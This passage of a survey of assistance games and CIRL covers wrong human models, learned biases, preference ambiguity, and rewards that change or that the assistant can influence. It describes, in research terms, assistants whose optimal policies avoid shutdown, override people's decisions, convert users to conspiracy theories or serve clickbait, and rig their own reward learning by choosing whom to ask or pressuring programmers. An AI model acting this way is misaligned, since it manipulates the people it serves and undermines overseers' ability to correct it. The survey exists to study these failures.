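Shah grants that assistance games may therefore have narrow safety margins, meaning that a small error in the human model could cause a catastrophe. In the example, if the person had picked A nine times in twenty, the assistant would have concluded at 81 to 1 that she preferred B. If she had picked it eleven times, the assistant would have been equally confident that she preferred A. A change in two choices reverses the conclusion, and the assistant cannot tell from the odds that it was close.

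He doubts that errors about the most important things are so easy to make. People give overwhelming evidence that they do not want to die, and a model of human behaviour would have to be very strange to read all of it the opposite way. One critic answered that such errors are more worrying if the assistant gets all its evidence from watching people pursue their goals, because that behaviour is weak evidence of how they would rank radically different futures. Few people spend the day trying to bring about utopia, even if they would like to live in one, so an assistant that took them to be noisily rational might conclude that they did not care much about it.

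Shah agreed that such a model would be bad if it treated people's physical movements as their only choices. A realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, and people can tell it that a future of universal slavery would be terrible. People do not always mean what they say, but he thought it plausible that researchers who worked on the problem for long enough could find a model that led to acceptable outcomes. Ideally, the researchers would use the AI's abilities to improve the model while they could still turn the AI off.

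That last suggestion depends on an off switch that works while the assistant's model of the human is still wrong. Assistance games do not guarantee one. In another comment, Shah wrote that the best policies in both assistance games and ordinary reward learning would tend to avoid shutdown, so he had not listed shutdown among the advantages of assistance games. If the narrow margin for error were the only objection, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for approaches with a wider margin.

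Shah has also argued that uncertainty produces much of the behaviour people want from a corrigible system, at least for a time. A CIRL assistant can accept many kinds of correction, learn preferences and hand over resources on request. He cares especially about systems near or somewhat above human ability, because people could use those to make later systems safe. Skade, who took the other side, agrees that this period matters but expects the assistant to accept corrections only while it has less common sense than people do. Once it was about as capable as a very clever person, it would guess what people wanted and no longer need to be told.

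The disagreement is about timing, and the theorems do not settle it. Whether a system still defers when it reaches human-level capability depends on what it has observed by then and how confidently it interprets those observations. The assistant in the habit example was overconfident after twenty choices, even though it had no advanced capabilities.

### Irrational people and wrong models of them

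The person in the example often picks what she does not want. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that an assistant can cope with this irrationality if it knows exactly how she is irrational and gives her true preferences some probability. On this view, the assistant goes wrong after it has finished learning only if its model of the human or its prior is misspecified.

The same twenty choices support this. In the table, the first assistant is the original one. The second knows that people who prefer B pick A 60% of the time out of habit, while people who prefer A pick it 90% of the time. The third mostly shares the first assistant's assumption, but assigns a 1% probability to such a habit and another 1% to a careless person who prefers A but picks it only 60% of the time. All three treat an objection as 90% reliable.

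| Assistant | Odds after 20 choices | Odds after one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes people pick what they prefer 90% of the time | 6,561 to 1 for A | 729 to 1 for A |
| Knows about the habit | About 505 to 1 for B | About 4,500 to 1 for B |
| Allows a little for habit and carelessness | About 1.1 to 1 for A | About 8 to 1 for B |

The person is equally irrational in every row. The assistant that understands her habit works out what she wants before she says anything. The third assistant cannot tell from her choices whether she is a habitual person who wants B or a careless one who wants A, because both would make the same choices. More choices of the same kind would not help. But the assistant knows it cannot tell, so one objection is enough to change its mind.

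The third assistant recovers because neither of the original explanations fits the evidence. Someone who prefers A and picks it 90% of the time would pick it twelve times or fewer in only about one in 2,400 sets of twenty choices. The first assistant compares the two explanations with each other but does not test whether both fit the evidence poorly.

Another commenter listed standard remedies for misspecification, such as including many different models, using more flexible models, and "safe Bayes", which gives each observation less weight when the model fits poorly. Reducing the weight is less effective here. If the first assistant gave each choice half its normal weight, it would reach 81 to 1 for A after twenty choices and 6,561 to 1 after forty. It would make the same mistake more slowly, which might give people time to notice.

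One of the post's authors doubts that anyone could eliminate misspecification without fully simulating human minds. This author prefers methods that tolerate a wrong human model, either by staying uncertain among several models or by replacing Bayesian updating with something that doesn't need a model of how people choose.

The commenter who blamed misspecification also considers uncertainty among models insufficient. CIRL makes the assistant corrigible at one level, because a person can correct its beliefs about her goal but not the assumptions it uses to interpret her corrections. The third assistant in the table goes one level further, since her behaviour can change its beliefs about which human model is right, but it still has fixed assumptions about how reliable her objections are and which models are possible. Ideally, people could correct an assistant at every level, but the commenter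 suspects that researchers do not yet have the mathematics to describe such a system.

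## Replacing the rational human

In the habit example, the assistant that knew about the habit worked out what the person wanted before she said anything. Russell's claim that assistance games can cope with imperfect people depends on whether a real assistant could have such knowledge, and on where it would come from. Researchers have tried writing it in by hand, learning it from data, and having the assistant infer it while it works.

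### A person who makes mistakes

The original method for solving CIRL works only for a perfectly rational person, and only in very small games. At each step it searches over every combination of an action for the assistant and a rule for the person, which specifies what she would do under each possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how quickly this search grows in a cooking game. The person wants a certain dish but cannot tell the assistant which. Each player prepares one ingredient per step or does nothing, and both score 1 if they complete her dish. With two ingredients, each player has three actions. With six possible recipes, there are 3⁶, or 729, rules for the person, which makes 2,187 combinations with the assistant's actions.

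Most of this search is unnecessary, because the person knows everything the assistant knows and θ as well. Any plan the assistant considers specifies how it will reply to each of her actions. The planning method can therefore calculate each action's value to her under each θ, and so which one she will take. It then has to search only the assistant's three actions. Malik and colleagues build this into the Bellman update, the standard step that computes a plan's value backwards from its end, and prove that the result is still optimal. With three recipes, this cut planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

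The new update also makes room for mistakes. For a rational person, it takes the value of her best action. For anyone else, it averages over her actions:

value of plan = reward now + γ Σₐ π(a) Q(a)

Here Q(a) is what her action a is worth, given the assistant's planned reply, and π(a) is the probability that she takes it.

Suppose that in the office-supplies game θ is 0.52, and the assistant plans to respond to two paperclips by making ninety more paperclips, to one of each by making fifty of each, and to two staples by making ninety more staples. The person's three options are worth 47.84, 51 and 44.16. If she is rational, she picks the best option and the plan is worth 51 to her. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks it about 96% of the time and the plan is worth 50.86. With β = 0.1, she picks it only 45% of the time and the plan is worth 48.42. The assistant can compare its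 plans this way and choose one that suits a more erratic person.

Malik and colleagues require that the assistant know π, the probability that the human takes each action, and that π depend on her Q-values, which take the assistant's future responses into account. They call this restriction broad because it admits many models from cognitive science. But it allows her to choose badly among her options only if she has valued them correctly, including what the assistant will do next.

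In their simulations, whether the person was trying to teach mattered much more than whether the assistant expected mistakes. A person who is teaching may signal that she wants a sandwich by doing nothing for a turn, since anyone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. When a noisily rational person taught, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time if the assistant expected noise, and 96% if it expected perfect rationality. When she was equally noisy but cooked as if she were alone, the same two assistants succeeded 41% and 36% of the time. Even an assistant with the correct model of her succeeded only 48% of the time.

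Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual robots. With five possible recipes, participants succeeded significantly more often with the robot that expected to be taught, and ten of the twelve preferred it. With fewer recipes, the robots did equally well. The participants knew which robot expected teaching, so the study provides little evidence about whether people teach unprompted. In Milli and Dragan's later analysis, the literal assistant did at least as well even with people who were trying to teach.

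### A person who is still finding out what she likes

Malik's cook may be clumsy, but she knows which dish she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, and the assistant then picks either that option or a different one. She finds out how good the chosen option was, but the assistant doesn't.

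Suppose an assistant orders a woman's lunch from one of four restaurants. Chan and colleagues first ask when the pair can be consistent, meaning that the average loss per lunch from not choosing the best restaurant shrinks towards zero. They can be if she requests the restaurant with the best average so far more often than any other. The assistant can then occasionally order from each restaurant regardless of her requests, doing so less and less often, so that her averages become accurate. The rest of the time, it orders from the restaurant she has requested most.

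An assistant that assumes a person already knows her own taste would see no point in trying different restaurants. Chan and colleagues prove that such an assistant can fail even if she always asks for the option that has been best so far. If the first meal at the better restaurant happens to be bad, she and the assistant may settle permanently on a worse one.

Chan and colleagues found that someone who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than someone who learns well. Their example is an old strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. Someone who follows it asks for the same restaurant again after a good lunch and for a different one, picked at random, after a bad lunch. This is a poor way to choose restaurants, because she leaves even the best one whenever it disappoints her. But if each lunch is either good or bad, the assistant can infer from her next request exactly how the last lunch went.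 The assistant then knows as much as she does and can choose as well as the best possible learner. By contrast, someone who has had twenty good lunches at one place and then a bad one will sensibly ask for that place again, so the assistant learns almost nothing about the bad lunch.

In simulations with four options and fifty rounds, an assisted win-stay-lose-shift player lost 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted learner lost 3.2. Chan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the player's requests must reveal about which option is best. With four options, the requests must carry at least 0.8 bits of this information for the assistant to be wrong at most 10% of the time. In a related example from *Human irrationality*, a person chooses whether to risk falling into a hole for one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whatever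 the rewards are, so she reveals nothing about them, while an over-optimistic person heads for the reward she values more.

These benefits depend on the assistant knowing what kind of learner it is helping. One simulated person asked for the best option so far nine times out of ten and otherwise asked at random. An assistant trained for her added 2.13 points. Assistants trained for five other kinds of people all made her worse off, by 3.95 points when the assistant assumed she already knew her taste. But the assistant trained for her also helped the three other imperfect learners, which suggests that designers might find a model that works tolerably for many people. Chan and colleagues tested no real people, and the options in their game never change in quality, so the person is discovering a fixed taste.

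### Learning how people go wrong

Both of these designs need someone to supply the model of the person. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn it from data instead. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An assistant that attributes this to the wrong bias, such as a taste for immediate pleasure, might infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

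Their method uses a neural network to model how the person plans. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs actions. The researchers train it until its actions match the person's. Then they hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards on a new map until the network reproduces what she did there.

For this to work, she must plan in the same way in similar tasks. Even then, a network could model a person who seeks rewards as one who avoids them, with every reward reversed. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that they already know what she wants in some tasks or that she plans nearly optimally. In the second case, they first train the network on simulated optimal behaviour.

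The experiments tested the method on random grids with twelve simulated people: one optimal, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six noisy versions of these. The table gives the reward an optimal planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group.

| Model of the person | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All twelve |
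|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, starting from optimal behaviour | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Assumed noisily rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumed optimal, with an exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The first four rows use the same kind of network, so they show that learning a person's biases beats assuming the wrong ones. The last row replaces the network with an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network loses far more through approximate planning than it gains from learning. This holds for the people without noise, for whom the exact planner does best even though it ignores their biases. For the noisy people, learning does far better, but Shah and colleagues report no exact planner that expects noise, and such a planner might have closed the gap.

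The version without known rewards needed the assumption of near-optimal planning. When Shah and colleagues left out the training on optimal behaviour, its score fell from 86% to about 3%.

### Inferring wants and biases together

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that infers a new person's preferences and biases during a single task, with no earlier tasks to learn from. The assistant only gives advice. The person thinks of an action, compares it with the assistant's suggestion and decides which to take, and the assistant updates its beliefs after each decision.

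In one of their two tests, simulated people each planned a day trip from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and would not consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If someone turns down a gallery 700 metres away, she may dislike art or she may be anchored to her route. If she then accepts a similar gallery 200 metres away, anchoring becomes more likely, and the assistant can suggest stops that bring her route closer to the first gallery. From 18 interactions onward, people with this assistant planned better trips than those with assistants that learned their preferences and then took over. It also outperformed versions that assumed everyone had the bias or that nobody did.

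The other test was a stock-keeping task in which people were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. They earned an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. A machine that knew the true reward and made every decision itself earned 187.6.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of this success to the person's ability to ignore bad advice. This protects her even when the assistant has misunderstood her, unless her biases lead her to accept bad advice. But the assistant knew the form of every bias in advance and had to infer only whether a person had it, or how strongly. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong in other ways, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of people. They also point out that an assistant with a very accurate model could exploit a person's biases to weaken her control.

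Good advice can do harm if the assistant misjudges how someone will use it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example in which a user can take a safe path worth 0.5 or a risky one that leads to a second choice, between +1 and −1. An inexperienced user takes the safe path when left alone, and would guess if they reached the second choice. The assistant recommends the risky path and then the option worth +1, which is the best possible plan. If the user follows each suggestion 30% of the time, the average result falls to 0.44, because the user sometimes accepts the first suggestion and ignores the second. At 90%, it would rise to 0.86.

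Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimates how often the user accepts its advice and what the user does when they don't. In their tests on a small grid, it did worst when it greatly overestimated the acceptance rate.

### One action, three explanations

Each of these designs assumes something about how people turn wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no design can avoid this. It describes a person as a reward function paired with a planning rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

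Suppose someone in the office-supplies game makes two paperclips. At least three pairs explain it.

| Planning rule | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She does whatever has the highest reward | Paperclips |
| She does whatever has the lowest reward | Anything but paperclips |
| She makes two paperclips whatever the reward | Nothing |

The same trick works for everything she will ever do. The first pair of reward function and planning rule gives a reward of 1 to each thing she actually does and 0 to everything else. The second reverses both the reward and the rule, and the third lists her behaviour. All three predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot distinguish them. If an assistant assumes nothing about her planning rule, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

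Physicists can accept this kind of ambiguity because, as the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, either of two theories will do for predicting if they will always make identical predictions. An assistant can't accept it, because it should make more paperclips under one explanation and get rid of them under another.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair.

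1. Any pair that fits her behaviour also generates it, so a program for the pair can be hardly any shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. Each of the three pairs above needs only a program for the behaviour plus a few lines of code. They are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
3. A sensible explanation has to contain more. It must say, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what she will pay for chocolate, and why it influences her less when she buys wine.
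4. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, reversing both its reward and its planning rule would add almost nothing to its length. Simplicity cannot tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

The third step is an argument, not a proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program. The fourth step does not depend on the conjecture and is more damaging to an assistant that relies on simplicity.

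When the person in Shah and colleagues' experiment was optimal, a developer who chose between the two networks by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one that inferred far worse rewards. The network that had not started from optimal behaviour correctly predicted actions on new maps 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the network that had. Yet the rewards it inferred earned about 3% of the maximum, compared with 88% for the other network.

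### Which errors the standard models forgive

Fixing the planning rule removes nearly all of the ambiguity. If a person is noisily rational in exactly the way the assistant assumes, her behaviour reveals how she ranks every course of action. Whether the assistant learns her preferences correctly therefore depends almost entirely on whether the assumed rule is right, or wrong in a harmless way.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact test for whether an error in the human model is harmless. Some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, make no practical difference. An error is harmless if the real person always behaves as the model predicts for someone whose reward function differs from hers only by such changes. If she behaves as the model predicts for someone with different wants, the assistant will attribute those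 wants to her.

Doubling β has the same effect on a noisily rational person's behaviour as doubling all her rewards, so a wrong β doesn't change the inferred ranking. A weaker condition is enough if the assistant only has to find out which actions are best. A noisily rational model then works for anyone who gives every action some chance and always takes the best one more often than any other, however her mistakes are distributed. The person in the habit example doesn't meet this condition, because she wants B but picks A more often.

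A model of a perfectly rational person allows no error. Harmless changes to the reward leave the best actions unchanged, so they cannot explain any departure from those actions. Perfect rationality, which CIRL's optimal policies rely on, is therefore the standard assumption that allows the least error, and replacing it with noisy rationality is an improvement.

But if the assistant needs the whole ranking, for instance because the best course of action is unavailable, a wrong β is the only error the noisily rational model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that an assistant that is wrong about which options a person was choosing from makes catastrophic mistakes in some cases.

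### Speech, context and shared psychology

Malik and colleagues do not let the cook in their example tell the assistant that she wants soup, as a real cook would. This restriction is meant to imitate how hard people find it to specify what they want, but most people can say a great deal about it. They can also explain a mistake afterwards, or warn an assistant that they always underestimate how long things take.

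Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also applies to speech, because speaking is behaviour. Someone who always acts against her own interests would say she wanted soup if she hated it. To learn from a person's words, an assistant has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is still an assumption about how wants lead to actions, but it is far safer than assuming a precise formula for the person's mistakes, and it lets the person correct some errors in that formula.

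Context helps in a similar way. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want to win his money. Or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by losing a large pot, because his confidence has convinced her that his cards are better. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, but either would explain the call. An observer could identify her aim by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she plays sensibly. Someone who could follow her reasoning would see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face. Following the reasoning in a human brain would require knowing which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

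People solve such problems every day by judging what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and see "no reason for despair", since an assistant with a few of the same assumptions might learn the rest from data.

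How much this would help an assistant depends on the question. Hardly anyone would interpret a scream as enjoyment, or think that a person who trips wanted to fall. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people disagree about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, with some changing their minds when they hear an argument. If someone never saves for old age, her friends may not agree on whether she is short-sighted or prefers to live for the present, and she may not know herself. An assistant that manages her money will need to know which it is, and it can't learn that from her behaviour.

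The work on imperfect people has therefore removed the third assumption, that the person acts well on her reward, by relying more on the fourth, that the assistant has a correct human model. The fourth remains in every design, though in weaker forms. Malik's assistant needs the person's exact probabilities, while De Peuter and Kaski's needs only a list of possible biases, and Shah's needs only a person who plans nearly optimally or some tasks with known rewards. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also identifies an accurate model of users as one of the two main difficulties in scaling assistance games to complex settings.

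These designs make an assistant more helpful, but none of the experiments includes an off switch. De Peuter and Kaski's advisory assistant leaves the person in control, whatever it believes about her, because she takes every action herself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that can act for an irrational person, and could change how she behaves, would gain by overriding her decisions, if only to make her pursue her own reward more efficiently.

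## Replacing the fixed reward

Every person in those experiments had the same θ throughout. Even Chan's lunch customer was discovering a taste that never changed. As Shah granted to Flint, the fixed reward is the worst fault in any plan to run CIRL literally. Dropping this assumption might take only one more variable in the model, but it might also change what the assistant is meant to do, because "what the person wants" is ambiguous if the person wants different things at different times.

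### A taste that changes by itself

Suppose a person picks A a hundred times in a row, and then her taste changes and she picks B every time. As in the habit example, the assistant assumes that people choose what they prefer 90% of the time. If it also assumes that θ is fixed, she has to pick B 101 times before it considers B her more likely preference.

This is easy to fix if the assistant treats θ as a hidden part of the state, with a 1% chance of switching before each choice. Between observations, its belief then moves slightly back towards even odds. After the same hundred choices of A, three choices of B bring the odds to about 9 to 1 in favour of B.

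Before each choice, an assistant like this can be at most 99% sure of her taste, so in the two-outcome off-switch game it will always defer to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A changing taste therefore gives the assistant a small but permanent reason to defer, provided it doesn't underestimate how often tastes change.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives a guarantee for a version of this case, in which the person sees a new θ each round. The players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned, minus a loss per round that shrinks towards zero. One policy in the pair gives the person's action for each θ, and the other gives the assistant's reply to each action. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Learning to track a changing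 goal is also hard in practice. In *ColorGrid* (2025), a leading method for training several agents together failed in a simulated environment where the assistant had to infer a partner's changing goal.

These are difficulties of computation and learning. The assistant's aim is still clear, which is to serve whatever θ the person has in each round. But the guarantee covers only preferences set before play begins. The same paper proves fundamental limits on learning if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds. Real people are not adversaries, so this doesn't show that an assistant couldn't help them, but their preferences do respond to what happens to them.

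### When the assistant can change the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, models an assistant whose actions affect what the person will want. The model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has a set of states, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function R_θ for each θ in Θ.

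It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in two ways. First, the transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so an action can change both. Second, each θ assigns a score to every step, including steps that happen while the person has a different θ. For example, a person can judge when sober what she does when drunk, and vice versa. Here θ includes anything in her mind that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs and moods.

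A policy is optimal for a given θ if it earns the most reward when that θ is used to score every step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could come to have.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In the next round, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the assistant showed him the theories, and has his ordinary preferences if it did nothing.

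| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score by Bob's ordinary preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Score by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary preferences and the assistant serves him for ten rounds. The assistant's best policy depends on which preferences we use for scoring.

| Preferences that score each round | Total if it never shows them | Total if it always shows them |
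|---|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Those he has in that round | 100 | 800 |
| Those he has at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Scoring by current preferences rewards the assistant for converting Bob, because he hates only the first round and enjoys the other nine. This is true even though counting how he feels at each moment seems respectful. Scoring by final preferences rewards conversion even in a single round, by 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first objective, and that chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closest to the second.

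The example also undermines the off-switch result. Suppose the assistant maximizes the total by current preferences and can ask Bob before showing him anything. Bob is perfectly rational and knows what he wants now, so he refuses every time, and the assistant gets 100. If it goes ahead without asking, it gets 800. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is −700, even though nobody has made a mistake and the assistant has no uncertainty. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the person decides by the same value the assistant receives. Here the assistant counts the pleasure of a future Bob whom the present Bob doesn't want to become, so dropping the fixed reward has broken the shared-payoff assumption too. Once the assistant has changed his preferences, Bob will agree to everything it asks to show him.

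Designers might try to remove the incentive by making the assistant plan only a short way ahead. Over two rounds, converting Bob yields 0 and doing nothing yields 20, so the assistant leaves him alone. But some influence raises reward immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender that plans one step ahead always serves clickbait, because its plan doesn't extend to the point where users stop trusting it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

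### Eight objectives and two men

Scoring the assistant by Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts out sceptical. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can also push that person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet. The assistant should make him a poet and keep him one if it serves his initial preferences, even though he would lose 10 in reward per round according to the preferences he would then have.

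Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, who starts with his ordinary preferences, and for Derek.

| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The θ he has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The θ he has at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet |
| Initial | The θ he had at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
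| Natural shifts | The θ he would have had without the assistant | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Myopic | His current θ, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | One θ that the designer selects | Depends on the θ | Depends on the θ |
| Constrained real-time | His current θ, but the assistant may not alter how θ develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
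| ParetoUD | Every θ he could have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

ParetoUD allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every θ the person could have. Among those policies, it selects one for which any alternative that scores higher under one θ scores lower under another. This permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. But when those selves disagree strongly, only inaction qualifies, which makes the assistant safe but useless. The constrained objective has a similar drawback, since it also rules out changes that would benefit the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

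### The same numbers with a different story

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is exercising, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The example has the same scores and transitions as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories.

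Many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, though some would call the nudging paternalistic. The two cases have identical states, scores and transitions, so no objective that uses only those can produce both behaviors. The relevant difference is that conspiracy theories mislead Bob whereas exercise probably does Diana good, and the model contains neither fact.

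A designer could add such facts, such as whether the person's beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete enough description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people in an open-ended setting. Someone would also have to decide which facts make a change of preferences legitimate.

Mathematically, a changing reward can be treated as just one more variable. A designer can put θ into the state and write a single reward function that depends on it. But the designer still has to choose which θ scores a step when the old and new ones disagree. The obvious choice is the current θ, which gives the real-time objective that converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen an objective, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem, if necessary by including the whole history in the state.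 Adding the extra variable is therefore easy, but only after the designer has decided whose evaluations count.

### Steering the learning process

The assistant in Bob's case knows his preferences and changes them. An assistant that is still learning what someone wants can also influence what it will learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the learner's choices can shift the reward function it should expect to learn.

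Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so by choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the goal. Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, so that asking the father is better whichever goal is held fixed. The child still asks the mother, because that yields 9 and asking the father yields 1.

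An agent can also raise its own score by refusing to learn. In one simulation, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but its learning rule gave each career a weight of one half until it asked. It never asked, went straight for the banker's money, and credited itself with 4.9. By the doctor's standard it had earned −0.1, while an agent that accepted the answer in advance earned 0.9.

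CIRL excludes this behaviour. θ is fixed before the assistant's first move, and under Bayes' rule no plan can predictably shift the assistant's average belief about θ. Shah defends assistance games on this ground, arguing that an optimal assistant has no reason to rig its learning relative to its own prior. Armstrong agrees, provided that the prior and the updates concern something the assistant cannot influence. He warns that a rule such as "start at even odds and then believe whatever the programmer says" looks like Bayesian learning but is easy to rig, because the assistant can pressure the programmer. The fixed reward is therefore part of what stops a CIRL assistant from steering what it learns.

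Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to restore this protection when the reward is not already fixed. If an assistant is told to maximize the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, it can write that reward itself. If it is told instead to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by doing so. The natural-shifts objective uses the same idea, but an assistant following it still makes Derek a poet. The objective also assigns no value to helping people want better things.

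Preventing rigging also conflicts with corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent rigging, designers must work out much of the process rigorously in advance. But people want to be able to correct an assistant later because they expect to get some of the design wrong.

Even a formally fixed reward may not prevent manipulation, because a fixed reward function can contain conditions. For example, a person can want food when hungry and none when full without their reward function changing. Armstrong imagines an assistant that predicts someone would refuse heroin if asked, but would want it after being forced to take it. Both predictions fit a reward function that favours no heroin if the assistant asks first and heroin if it uses force first. An assistant that finds this function plausible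 may decide to use force, and by its own standards it would not have rigged anything. Shah agrees that such cases are a problem but attributes them to a bad prior or update rule. He also concedes that assistance games are nowhere near a solution for people who acquire new preferences.

### Preferences that somebody has to assemble

Armstrong doubts that a person has a complete θ even at a single moment. He thinks people hold partial preferences between situations that differ in one respect within a simplified mental picture. Someone may prefer being rich to being poor, or think an embarrassing scene is worse with witnesses. Such preferences can conflict, and they provide little guidance about situations the person has never imagined.

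Suppose an assistant asks someone what she really wants, and she answers "money" and confirms it when asked again. If she knows her θ, as CIRL assumes, the assistant has good reason to start maximizing her money. If "money" is only a partial preference, the assistant should ask what she would think of being rich if her money bought nothing and everyone despised her. Armstrong thinks that assuming people know their reward is harmless in many circumstances, but disastrous if an assistant takes the assumption to the extreme.

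In his view, θ is the output of a procedure that combines partial preferences, and the result depends on the procedure. For example, the person in the office-supplies game might put the weight on paperclips at 0.8 for loose notes, 0.3 for reports and 0.3 for receipts. If the assistant takes the mean, θ is about 0.47 and it makes fifty paperclips and fifty staples. If it takes the median, θ is 0.3 and it makes ninety staples. The assistant can't tell from her three answers which method to use.

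Armstrong would let people's preferences about their own preferences guide the synthesis, so that a wish to be less greedy could reduce the weight on money. But these higher-level preferences can also conflict. Someone may want a simple moral system and also want to keep all the complexity of what she values. His proposal therefore starts from a default procedure, chosen by the designers, that only certain of her preferences may modify. He has also suggested that, if the synthesized preferences were safe enough, people might want the AI to nudge them subtly towards those preferences, because they would resent a machine telling them what they truly prefer. An assistant built to discover θ would then also be changing people's preferences to match what it had synthesized.

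### Who supplies the value judgement

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond to Carroll and colleagues. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so a standard that usually recommends inaction is of little use. Their assistant improves a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit restricts conflict among her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another restricts how much she would regret the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

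Bob's conversion satisfies the limit on regret, since by the end he would not want anything to have gone differently. Some other limit has to exclude it, and Kanwal and Tran include protection against manipulation in their aims. But designers then have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much to tolerate. Making these judgements explicit, as the proposal does, is better than leaving them hidden in a training method, but designers still can't derive them from the person's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole populations, where assistants that follow today's values may fail to keep up as society changes.

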